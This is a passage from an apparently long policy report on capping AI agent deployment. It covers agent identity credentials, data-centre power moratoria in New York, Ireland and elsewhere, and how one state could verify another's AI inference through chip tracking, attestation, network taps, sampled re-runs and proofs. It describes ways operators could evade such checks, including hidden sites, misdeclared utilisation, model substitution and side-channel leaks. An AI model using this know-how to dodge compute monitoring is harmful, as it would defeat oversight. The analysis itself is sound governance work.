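Estonia has about 1.4 million people. If each person had one code and could run one copy per code, they could run at most 1.4 million agents. With 1,000 copies per code, the limit would be 1.4 billion. Companies would need their own allowance, and the government would have to stop people from setting up new companies to get more. It would also have to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many fake identities. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

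Limiting how many copies of an agent share a credential would be harder. A bank could allow each credential only one session at a time, but 100 copies could still use the same credential to log in to 100 different services. To catch them, every service would have to check a central register whenever an agent logged in.

Many agents would never present a credential. For example, half a million copies looking for flaws in downloaded software could do the whole search on their operator's own machines. Identity checks are more useful for actions that have to go through a service, such as payments and telephone calls. Chan and colleagues suggest that payment services could limit the rate of requests from agents without IDs. This would slow those agents down where they could do harm, even if nobody knew how many there were.

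### Privacy and exclusion

A central register that can count copies of an agent can also be used to track people online. South and colleagues warn that identity providers could track an agent's activity across services and build a detailed profile of its user. One remedy is to give the agent a different pseudonym for each website. Another is to give it a verifiable credential that reveals only the facts the website needs, and that the agent can present without going through a central provider each time.

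Both remedies would make copies harder to count, because websites couldn't match the pseudonyms and the issuer might never learn that an agent had used its credential. A government would have to choose between strong privacy and a reliable count, or find a cryptographic method that reveals excessive use without revealing where it happened.

Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Chan and colleagues add that companies might rank users by data that correlates with fraud and unfairly deny some of them service. To address these risks, they mainly propose requiring IDs only where AI systems can have a large effect, such as in big financial transactions or when contacting people.

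People who run their own agents have no deployer to issue IDs, so they could be locked out of services. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for website owners to get security certificates. They also say that services should still admit agents without IDs. These proposals answer the objection about exclusion well, but they give up most of what identity requirements could do to limit the number of agents, because anyone could get a credential automatically and agents could manage without one.

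### Credentials that work across borders

Agents use services in many countries, so a national credential is of limited use unless other countries accept it. According to Ansari, no state can build shared certification authorities and mutual recognition alone. China's guidelines promote mutual recognition of certification and testing results, but the passage on this doesn't mention results from other countries.

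States would need compatible credential formats and a list of issuers that each of them trusted. This may be difficult if China and the United States develop separate systems for agents, which Geopolitechs considers a serious possibility. States would also need similar standards for checking the person behind an agent. Otherwise, operators would go to the most careless issuer and use its credentials everywhere. Something like this happened with website privacy certificates. The company TRUSTe often issued them without checking anything, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

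Revocations also have to reach other countries quickly. If Estonia cancelled a credential at noon and Brazilian banks updated their lists once a day, the agent could keep making payments in Brazil until the next update. The two countries would also need rules on when one must tell the other who is behind an agent, and on how to handle requests about journalists or dissidents.

Identity requirements would help states trace fraud by private operators, which is in their common interest. If a treaty limited the number of agents, states would also have to agree how many copies of an agent one credential may cover. Each state would be issuing credentials to its own companies and agencies. A valid signature would show that the state had issued a credential, but not how many copies were using it or how many agents were running without one.

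## Do caps on electricity or data-centre capacity limit AI use?

A government can enforce a cap on data-centre capacity without knowing who the customers are or how many agents they run. It could set a national total and divide it among operators, or set a ceiling for each site. It could also freeze grid connections or permits, which would hold capacity at what operators have already built or won permission to build. Requiring operators to report energy use would show how much power data centres use without limiting it.

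Freezes and reporting duties are now common, but governments adopted nearly all of them to protect electricity grids, household bills and the environment rather than to limit AI. The details of the rules reflect those aims.

### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first American state to freeze permits for large data centres. Executive Order No. 62 applies to new or expanded data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental agency must stop processing certain discretionary permits for them, which can include wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause lasts until another agency studies the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, according to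 Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

*The battle for megawatts* (Tokarev, 2026) reports that projects with nearly 12 gigawatts of potential demand were waiting for grid connections in New York in May 2026. That total overstates what the pause stopped, because developers would probably have taken many years to build all of it. Tokarev also cites an International Energy Agency figure that data centres added about 70 terawatt-hours to the world's electricity use in 2025, equivalent to an average of 8 gigawatts. The queue in one state therefore exceeded a year of worldwide growth, although the comparison is rough because the queue counts possible demand and not average use.

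The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including the Empire AI consortium, and does not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Construction that already has its permits can continue, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *America’s AI buildout needs clear rules, not moratoriums*. The order is probably not meant to limit AI, since it exempts an AI research consortium but freezes new large data centres even if they do no AI work.

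New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June that would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centres with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* says Hochul will probably veto the bill by the end of the year.

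### Ireland's freeze and what came after

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the CRU, the country's energy regulator. In November 2021, the CRU told grid operators to connect a new data centre only if the connection was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The CRU maintained that a moratorium wasn't appropriate, but the restrictions amounted to one in practice, according to William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. Tokarev describes new connections around Dublin as effectively frozen for three years.

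Demand kept rising anyway, because data centres with existing contracts could continue to grow. The CRU's figures imply that data centres used about 7.3 terawatt-hours in 2023 and 9.4 in 2025, an increase of more than a quarter. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, forecasts that contracts already signed will bring this to 14.6 terawatt-hours by 2034, which would be 31% of Ireland's electricity.

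The CRU replaced the freeze with new conditions on 12 December 2025. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power it requests from the grid. Within six years, it must also cover at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) gives the threshold for these conditions as 10 MVA (megavolt-amperes), or roughly 10 megawatts for a data centre. Grid operators must consider whether the local network is short of capacity. The policy applies only to new connection applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

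These rules set no upper limit on the size of a data centre. A developer that can pay for enough power plants and wind farms can build one as large as the local grid can take.

### Amsterdam, Singapore and European energy reports

Amsterdam paused new data centres for a year in 2019, and Frankfurt uses zoning to control where companies build them. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a small amount of capacity, for which companies had to compete. Singapore's policy is the closest of the three to a national cap on capacity, since the government decides how many megawatts to release. It limits capacity because land and clean power are scarce there.

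The European Union has relied more on disclosure. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their energy use. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) calls the EU's data-centre rules a good first step but recommends binding targets for efficiency and renewable energy. It also argues for measuring the servers' combined electricity use. A cap on that figure would limit AI better than a cap on the whole site's use, because an operator couldn't make room for more chips just by improving the cooling. The paper also finds that the EU's AI Act didn't address the energy used for inference, and proposes interpreting the Act to include it.

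The reports haven't given the public a clear picture of individual sites. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, December 2026) describes a database of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 European countries. The journalists and their partners had to estimate each site's energy use, and found that electricity use could rise tenfold if companies built most of the roughly 800 planned sites. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, June 2026) reports that a dispute over nuclear power has delayed a planned EU sustainability label for data centres.

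European governments are also trying to expand data-centre capacity. The EU was planning to at least triple its capacity within five to seven years when thousands of people marched in Dublin in early November for a moratorium on large new data centres, according to *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026).

### American votes and bills

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the most on record (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were mainly worried about electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Texas may follow New York, since Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium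 until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

Most federal bills on data-centre power are about who pays for it. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centres pay for grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). A bipartisan Senate bill would make new data centres of at least 20 megawatts cover the extra costs they impose on the power system. It would also let states require data centres to accept limits on electricity use or compete for access to power (Harder, 2026, *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*). A state could use those powers to cap data-centre capacity, though the bill doesn't require it to. In early December, Representative Debbie Dingell introduced a bill for a federal permit system in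 which developers would have to disclose how much electricity and water they expected to use (Edwards, 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026 out of concern about AI itself. The bill opens with warnings from AI executives and researchers about mass unemployment and human extinction. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy use and could inspect sites.

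The Limits to AI Act has a similar mix of motives. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents it as a response both to AI that people can't control and to data centres' energy use, water use and pollution. The act comes from CASSE, which campaigns for an economy that doesn't grow. CASSE's *Steady State Economy Act Draft Table of Contents* explains that the group drafts and publishes "feeder bills" for a larger law it proposes. The Limits to AI Act appears to be one of them, so its publication doesn't mean anyone has introduced it in Congress.

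### More AI from the same megawatts

A shortage of power holds back deployment. Tokarev notes that Microsoft has had AI chips in storage because it lacked the electricity to install them. A company in that position can't run more AI until it gets more power or uses its existing power more efficiently.

Owners can often run more AI on the same power, though, because a freeze on new capacity doesn't stop them from replacing old chips. Going by the agent benchmark described earlier, and allowing for the GB300's higher power draw, a 34-megawatt site could run about 28,000 agents if filled with H200s or 575,000 if filled with GB300s. The benchmark probably overstates the gain, but even a quarter of it would be a fivefold increase.

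Owners don't replace everything at once. If they move a share *f* of their power to new chips that do *g* times as much work per watt, then

Output after ÷ output before = 1 − *f* + *f* × *g*

The table uses gains of 1.5 times and ten times. The first is close to the gain per rated watt that NVIDIA's next generation achieved on one test, and the second is the planning figure given earlier.

| Share of power moved to new chips | Output if the gain is 1.5 times | Output if the gain is 10 times |
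|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 5.5 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 10 times |

A government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold output steady. If work per watt doubled every year, a cap of 1,000 megawatts would have to fall to 125 megawatts after three years. Owners would have to switch off equipment they had already paid for, which is much harder to demand than a pause on building.

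Sanders's bill would deal with part of this by barring upgrades as well as new construction, but it doesn't define an upgrade. Replacing every server in a hall would presumably count, but replacing a failed chip with a newer model might not, and a software update that doubles output almost certainly wouldn't. New York's order covers expansions, but a company that replaced its chips without using more power probably wouldn't need a new environmental permit.

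### Which computing the cap covers

An electricity meter doesn't show what the electricity is for. New York's order applies to data centres in general, apart from the exempt uses, so an operator could move ordinary business software out of a building and fill the space with AI chips. Irish data centres used an average of about 1.1 gigawatts in 2025. If their owners used all of that power for GB300s, they could run about 18 million coding agents without a new grid connection.

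A power cap doesn't distinguish training from inference. With the reported ratio of one part training to four parts inference, a company that stopped training could increase its inference by 25% within the same limit. The cap would then have helped a government trying to slow training, but made things slightly worse for one trying to limit deployment.

Sanders's bill uses two tests meant to single out AI data centres. A site of any size counts if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale". A site also counts if it exceeds 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its equipment with liquid. Modern AI racks easily meet the 20-kilowatt threshold, as the racks of 36 GB200 chips described earlier have power budgets of around 50 kilowatts.

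The physical test is easy to check, but it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather. The test based on use would cover smaller AI sites, but officials would have to decide what "at scale" means and find out what the owner was running, the same problems they would face with use-based licences.

### Companies that make their own power

A data centre with its own gas turbines can grow without a larger grid connection. If a rule limits the connection to 40 megawatts and the owner adds 200 megawatts of turbines, the site can run on 240 megawatts. A technology industry official told Harder that stricter conditions for grid-connected sites could push some developers to build entirely off the grid.

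Governments often encourage on-site generation because it protects other customers from shortages and higher bills. President Trump invited large technology companies to the White House to commit to developing their own power, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, although the plants must sell into the wholesale market. Britain's Data Centre Covenant, announced in November 2026, lets favoured projects generate power on site while they wait for a connection, according to Alexander's *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (2026). These policies make sense for the grid, but they weaken any limit on AI that works through grid connections.

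A cap can avoid this by counting the site's total electrical load, wherever the power comes from. Sanders's bill does so, and New York's order counts what a data centre can consume. A freeze on environmental permits may also stop the turbines, since a gas plant usually needs an air permit. So a permit freeze would probably limit AI better than a connection freeze.

### Many small sites

Before the AI boom, data centres typically needed 10 to 25 megawatts, according to an analyst quoted in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). One planned in Louisiana would use 5 gigawatts. New York's 50-megawatt threshold stops sites that large but allows any number of sites of the traditional size. In Orangetown, New York, DataBank wants approval for a 15-megawatt expansion, and its lawyer told Rockland County Business Journal that both phases together would stay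 under the limit. The local planning board has since ordered a deeper environmental review, which could delay the project more than the governor's order does.

A 49-megawatt site with GB300s could run about 820,000 coding agents, and a company could build ten such sites. Spreading computing across sites, like renting chips, works much better for inference than for training.

Sanders's bill adds up the capacity of adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites with the same owner. If a network link counts as a connection, this rule would stop one company from splitting its capacity to stay under 20 megawatts. It wouldn't stop ten separate companies from each building a site and renting it to the same customer, unless officials could show that the sites ran AI at scale.

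### Where blocked projects go

A local freeze on new data centres can move AI deployment without reducing it, because developers have some choice about where to build and a chatbot works much the same whether its chips are in New York or Ohio. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a data-centre project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute, which campaigns against the industry's expansion, argues that such moves are a reason for a national moratorium.

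Singapore's pause on new data centres is the best-known international example. Many developers built in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which became one of the region's largest data-centre markets. But Johor also offered cheaper land and plenty of power, so some of those data centres would probably have been built there anyway.

There are few good figures on how much blocked capacity gets built elsewhere. Korolov cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, of at least 75 American projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Those projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly the same as the total for all of 2025. The count doesn't separate cancelled projects from late ones or show how many developers built the same capacity elsewhere. Even if most did, the need to secure land, permits and a grid connection for a new site would have slowed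 deployment for a while. Large electrical transformers alone now take more than two years to arrive in the United States, according to Tokarev.

By August 2026, 127 other American jurisdictions had imposed moratoria, so moving a data-centre project to a neighbouring jurisdiction is getting harder. A national freeze would prevent projects from moving elsewhere in the country but not abroad, so Sanders's bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The ban would at first cover almost every country, including American allies, and would push them to buy chips from China or make their own.

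### The arguments over moratoria

Many critics of moratoria also want tighter control of AI. In the Brookings Institution's *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue that a pause is useful only if governments also gather data, require transparency and work with the communities and companies involved. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) also argues, from the left, that blocking buildings won't give the public control over how companies develop AI. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that Sanders's bill ties the end of the moratorium to conditions ranging from union labour to product safety.

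These are good objections to treating a moratorium as a complete AI policy. A moratorium doesn't make any existing model safer, and Congress might take many years to meet all of Sanders's conditions. But the objections don't show that a moratorium would fail to limit deployment. A government could want both oversight and a limit on scale, and a moratorium might give it time to set up that oversight.

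*Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez push sweeping pause on US AI data centre construction* (2026) reports that opponents also argue a moratorium would help China. Tokarev, who invests in AI infrastructure and energy, warns that restrictions push investment abroad and notes that China added nearly 500 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025. That figure is the peak output of plants that supply the whole Chinese economy, so it is a poor measure of how much AI China can run. Advanced chips seem to limit Chinese AI more than electricity does, which is why Chinese companies rent so many abroad.

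The argument is weak against New York's order, because American companies can build in other states. It is much stronger against a long national freeze. American output would still grow as owners replaced their chips, if the law allowed it, but China could both replace chips and add new sites. Sanders's text quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporting a pause if other countries and companies paused too. A capacity cap that applied to both countries would largely answer the objection, provided each could check the other's capacity.

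The best argument for capping electricity use is that people already measure it. Utilities meter large customers to bill them, and grid operators have to know each site's maximum demand before connecting it. Ireland's statistics office can publish the metered consumption of the country's data centres, but no comparable national figure exists for tokens or agents. A large data centre also can't run without a lot of power.

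Utilities collect electricity meter readings for billing. To use them, a government would need to gather them from every supplier, add meters for on-site generators, and have a reliable list of which customers are data centres. This takes deliberate work. In Europe, data centres' electricity is metered, but Schmidt and Joyner's team still had to estimate how much each site used.

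## How could one state check what runs in another's data centres?

A government can order its own utilities and cloud providers to hand over records, but not foreign ones. A foreign government that wanted to break an agreement could also help its companies falsify their records. The other parties would have to find any data centres that government hadn't declared, and confirm what the declared ones were running. States already have tools for finding data centres, though these work best on large sites. Engineers are still developing most of the equipment needed to confirm what runs inside.

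### Looking for undeclared data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use national technical means, its own ways of observing another state, without the other's cooperation. Inspections need the inspected state's permission, and chips that report their own location or use need chip manufacturers' help. The paper is about unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, but a hidden data centre looks much the same from outside whether it trains models or runs them.

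Commercial satellites can take pictures with a resolution of less than a metre, which is enough to show cooling equipment and deliveries. Infrared images can also reveal heat, and nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses ends up as heat. A state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

A state could get data on another's power grid through espionage or from devices that measure activity on the grid. Analysts could then convert a site's energy use into a rough estimate of its computing. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures by comparing them with its electricity consumption. But a small data centre is hard to detect in national totals. A hidden 34-megawatt site would add about 3% to the average power that Irish data centres used in 2025, and a 3.4-megawatt site would add 0.3%. The other state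 could also hide the data centre inside a power plant.

Supply records can help reveal undeclared data centres of any size. If a country imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, customs data may show the excess, and banks may notice unusual payments. Shell companies make the imports and payments harder to spot, and neither source helps much with chips that a country makes itself.

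Baker and colleagues propose following chips from the factory until somebody destroys them. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the production list and ask to see them. The chance of catching a diversion is

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(chips checked)

If a state had diverted 10,000 of its million chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of the state's chips, so they would have to trace those already sold.

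Whistleblowers and spies can also reveal hidden data centres of any size, if enough people know about them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 over its misuse of customer funds, and three people who had exposed the misuse later received $83 million. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum too, because someone who exposed a state's secret data centre would risk more than their job.

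Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which suggests that training such models would be hard to keep secret. Running a finished model probably takes far fewer researchers, although a hidden site would still need builders, maintenance staff and suppliers.

The table gives a rough idea of which methods suit which sites, using the power and agent figures for GB300 chips from earlier sections.

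| Size of hidden site | Power | Coding agents it could run | What would most likely reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 3.4 MW | 57,500 | Insiders or missing chips |
| 10,000 chips | 34 MW | 575,000 | The same, and perhaps heat or local grid data |
| 1.5 million chips | 5 GW | 85 million | Almost any method |

Inference is easy to split up, so a state that wanted to hide it would do better with many small sites than one large one. Baker and colleagues would treat scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster, which closes the legal loophole but doesn't make the buildings easier to find. They expect whistleblowers and chip tracking to be better than satellites at detecting small sites.

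### What counts as large-scale use

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale use, which they define as the amount of computing that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Checking anything smaller would mean intruding on many more computer owners, and small violations could fall within the margins of error and go undetected.

The definition is based on the size of training runs and fits deployment less well. Ten thousand GB300s could run 575,000 agents for a week, perhaps to search for software flaws. That would use 70,000 chip-days, less than the 120,000 that 2,000 chips would provide over two months. The owner would have to declare the data centre, but might be able to hide what it ran that week. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

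### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for large-scale use. Each layer could in principle be enough to verify compliance with an entire agreement, so states wouldn't have to rely on any one of them. The table summarises how ready Baker and colleagues judged each layer to be in 2025.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips record and sign what they run | Some features exist, but probably aren't secure enough |
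| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips or servers | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other physical signals | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Could start with little preparation |
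| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Already in use for other agreements |

Chip security features could show most clearly what is running. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it has approved system software. That software could produce an attestation, a signed statement that a certain model generated a certain output from a certain input. The chip could also keep a protected count of these statements, so the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed.

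The difficulty is trusting the chip. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor. China would have little reason to trust a statement that depended on NVIDIA's keys. The paper also says that attestation relies on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

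*Trust, but verify* (2025) points out that a provider can use attestation to prove that a protected machine is running a model without proving that this machine answers its customers. Under a limit on deployment, the provider could run the permitted number of copies on protected machines and additional copies elsewhere.

Network taps avoid this reliance on the AI chips. A tap between individual chips would capture the most, but engineers would have to modify proprietary connections that carry terabytes per second. Connections between servers are easier to tap and carry around 100 gigabytes per second. That would still fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap could record only a sample or would have to process the data immediately. Even with the recorded data, showing that a cluster ran only what its owner declared is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

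Analog sensors would show whether the declared work accounts for all the time that the chips were running. One way to check this is

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and their owner declares inference totalling 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, this would take about 702,000 chip-hours, nearly all the time available. But if the owner had secretly reached 60%, the work would have taken only 468,000 chip-hours, leaving 35% of the chips' time for undeclared work.

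This gap is hard to close for inference because utilisation depends on how quickly each user gets an answer. In the SemiAnalysis test described earlier, the slow setting produced about 30 times as many tokens per chip as the fast one. An owner could declare a fast service, run a slow one and secretly use the spare capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could confirm the speed. That would help with a public chatbot, but not with agents that a company runs for itself.

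The three layers that rely on people need less new technology. In a whistleblower programme, the state would regularly send relevant employees to an office the inspectors controlled. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees could also check the declarations about their own work, since someone may notice a false figure without knowing why it is false. Interviews can expose people who are trying to keep a secret but can't keep their stories consistent.

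Spying needs no cooperation from the state being watched, and smaller states could rely on larger ones to do it. But Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably track all the computing in a rival's data centres (*Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). All three layers would also weaken as AI took over more of the work, because fewer people would know about a violation.

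### Checking one answer from start to finish

The most detailed plan for checking inference is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026. It assumes that two hostile states want to inspect each other and that neither trusts the other's chips. A check would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers put taps on the links between a group of a few hundred AI chips and the outside network. Prompts come in and answers go out through these links.
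2. Each tap converts the traffic into hashes, which are short strings that change if anyone alters the underlying data. The inspectors receive the hashes but can't read the data from them.
3. The operator keeps the original data, along with a log saying which hashes belong to which request and how the model produced the answer.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator must hand over the matching data and can't substitute anything else, because the hashes would no longer match.
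5. The data goes into an isolated set of computers inside the same data centre, which check it against the hashes.
6. These computers run the declared model on the same input and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. If everything matches, the inspectors learn only that the check succeeded. If it doesn't, the two sides investigate.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference on a decentralised network, also chooses its samples only after the operators have committed to their data. Operators who knew the sample in advance could behave honestly for the sampled requests and cheat on the others.

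The inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. By the same formula as for missing chips, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching an operator that misreports 1% of its requests, and 3,000 checks have the same chance of catching one that misreports 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of requests.

A small percentage of requests can still be a lot of AI use, though. In the draft's example, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests. Repeating the checks every day makes small violations easier to catch. If an operator misreported 0.03% of requests every day, 3,000 daily checks would have about a 59% chance of catching it on the first day and more than a 99% chance within a week.

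### Why an honest re-run may not match

An honest operator can still fail an exact comparison. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the settings always chose the most likely next token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total. The order can depend on how many requests a chip is processing together. A tiny difference in the total may change one token, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

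One solution is to reproduce the original conditions exactly. Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation and a way to remove each, such as replaying an entire batch of requests or using whole-number arithmetic. The low-trust draft argues that operators mainly need to record the type of chip, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips and the size of each batch. It reproduces the outputs of a model with 4 billion parameters this way, but frontier models are much larger.

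A commenter on the draft objected that all of an operator's software would have to behave predictably, and that any update could break this. The author replied that much inference software already behaves predictably, including DeepSeek V4's. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. This suggests that a limit on deployment may be easier to check in this respect than a limit on training.

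The other solution is to allow small differences and test for any too large to be accidental. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the operator save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. In its experiments, the method detected a different model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that needs only the output tokens. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model from a compressed 4-bit version with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

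These tests are mostly designed to catch providers that save money by secretly using a cheaper model. The same cheating matters for a limit on deployment, because an operator that declared a large model but ran a small one would have chip time left over for hidden work. However, the results come from experiments, and a state could spend years looking for a way to evade these methods.

### What the checks would cost

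Re-running a model to check every answer would be prohibitively expensive, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026), so most proposals check only a sample. Storing the text of prompts and answers is much cheaper, and Baker and colleagues estimate that it would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference. The low-trust draft sets a goal of keeping the total cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Nobody can confirm whether the system meets that goal until engineers have built it.

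Zero-knowledge proofs could let an operator prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs, even to the inspectors' computers. But they are slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

Even at this speed, proofs are useful if inspectors check only a sample of requests. The low-trust draft calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of its example fleet, could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the inspectors could be 95% confident that the operator had misreported less than 0.028% of requests. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, if the computation needed per proof kept growing with model size as it did in the original tests.

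Another problem would remain even with more chips. *FlashProve-Next* explains that these proofs normally cover a whole-number version of the model, while the real service uses faster, less exact arithmetic. The two can produce different answers, and when they differ, an honest operator cannot prove that its answer was correct.

### How to protect secrets

The computers that re-run the model would hold its parameters and customers' private messages, so both sides would have to be sure that nothing leaked. In the low-trust draft, at least three sets of computers do each check. The inspected state trusts one set, the inspecting state another and a third party the last. The computers' only outside connections are tightly controlled links, and they release a result only if all the sets agree.

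Even this could leak a little information, because a malicious computer could be programmed to disagree and so send its owner one bit. The draft therefore proposes a maximum number of faults, after which the parties would investigate.

Harack and colleagues would check the inspected state's encrypted data in a neutral data centre that the states built and guarded together. The low-trust draft prefers that data not leave its original site, even when encrypted, although its author hasn't ruled out shared sites. A neutral site would be easier to guard than hundreds of separate ones, but a break-in could expose the secrets of many companies at once.

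Some customers pay for services that keep no record of their prompts, which would make a later re-run impossible. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own copies. The low-trust author would like to re-examine old records as detection software improves, which would require longer storage. For a limit on the amount of inference, a short storage period is probably the better choice, since inspectors mainly need to confirm the totals.

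### Work that never leaves the building

A company could run thousands of agents on a research project for a month and send out only a short report. The taps would record little, because the agents' messages to one another could stay within the monitored group of chips. Inspectors would therefore also have to account for the chips' time, which raises the difficulties described above.

Inspectors could also test the chips' memory. The low-trust draft suggests filling it with random data and demanding random pieces back within a short deadline. A machine that was secretly holding a model wouldn't have enough room for all the data. Filling the memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes and interrupt normal work, so inspectors couldn't do it constantly.

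Data might also leave by a route that has no tap, such as radio signals or power lines. According to the draft, it is realistic to hold such leaks below thousands of bits per second, but not to stop them completely. At four characters per token, 1,000 bits per second is enough for about 30 tokens per second. Nobody could secretly serve millions of customers at that speed, but a state could extract the results of a hidden research project.

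### Are totals enough?

The low-trust author wants evidence that can identify every pass through a model. The author doesn't think it is enough to verify aggregate figures, such as the share of computing that goes to inference, because they reveal little about whether a state is running an unapproved model or using an approved one for a forbidden purpose.

That is a good argument for rules about which models may run and what they may do. A limit on deployment scale is different because it applies to a total. If a treaty allowed a state to generate up to a trillion tokens a day, inspectors wouldn't need to read them. But they would still need to check individual jobs, because an operator could report inference as training or as a file transfer. Power readings could help distinguish these, but the studies of cloud providers showed that an operator may be able to disguise one kind of work as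 another.

A limit on quantity is less prone to false alarms than a ban on particular uses. To detect forbidden uses, the draft would have AI inspectors read samples of the text, and commenters warned that the inspectors would often be wrong. A cheating state could then dismiss a real violation as another mistake. Inspectors who only count tokens and re-run samples wouldn't have to judge how the AI was being used, though technical faults would still cause some false alarms. With 3,000 checks a day, an error rate of 0.1% would produce about three false alarms daily.

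The parties would need to agree in advance how to handle these. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to closer investigation, a temporary shutdown of the data centre or partial penalties.

### How soon could this work?

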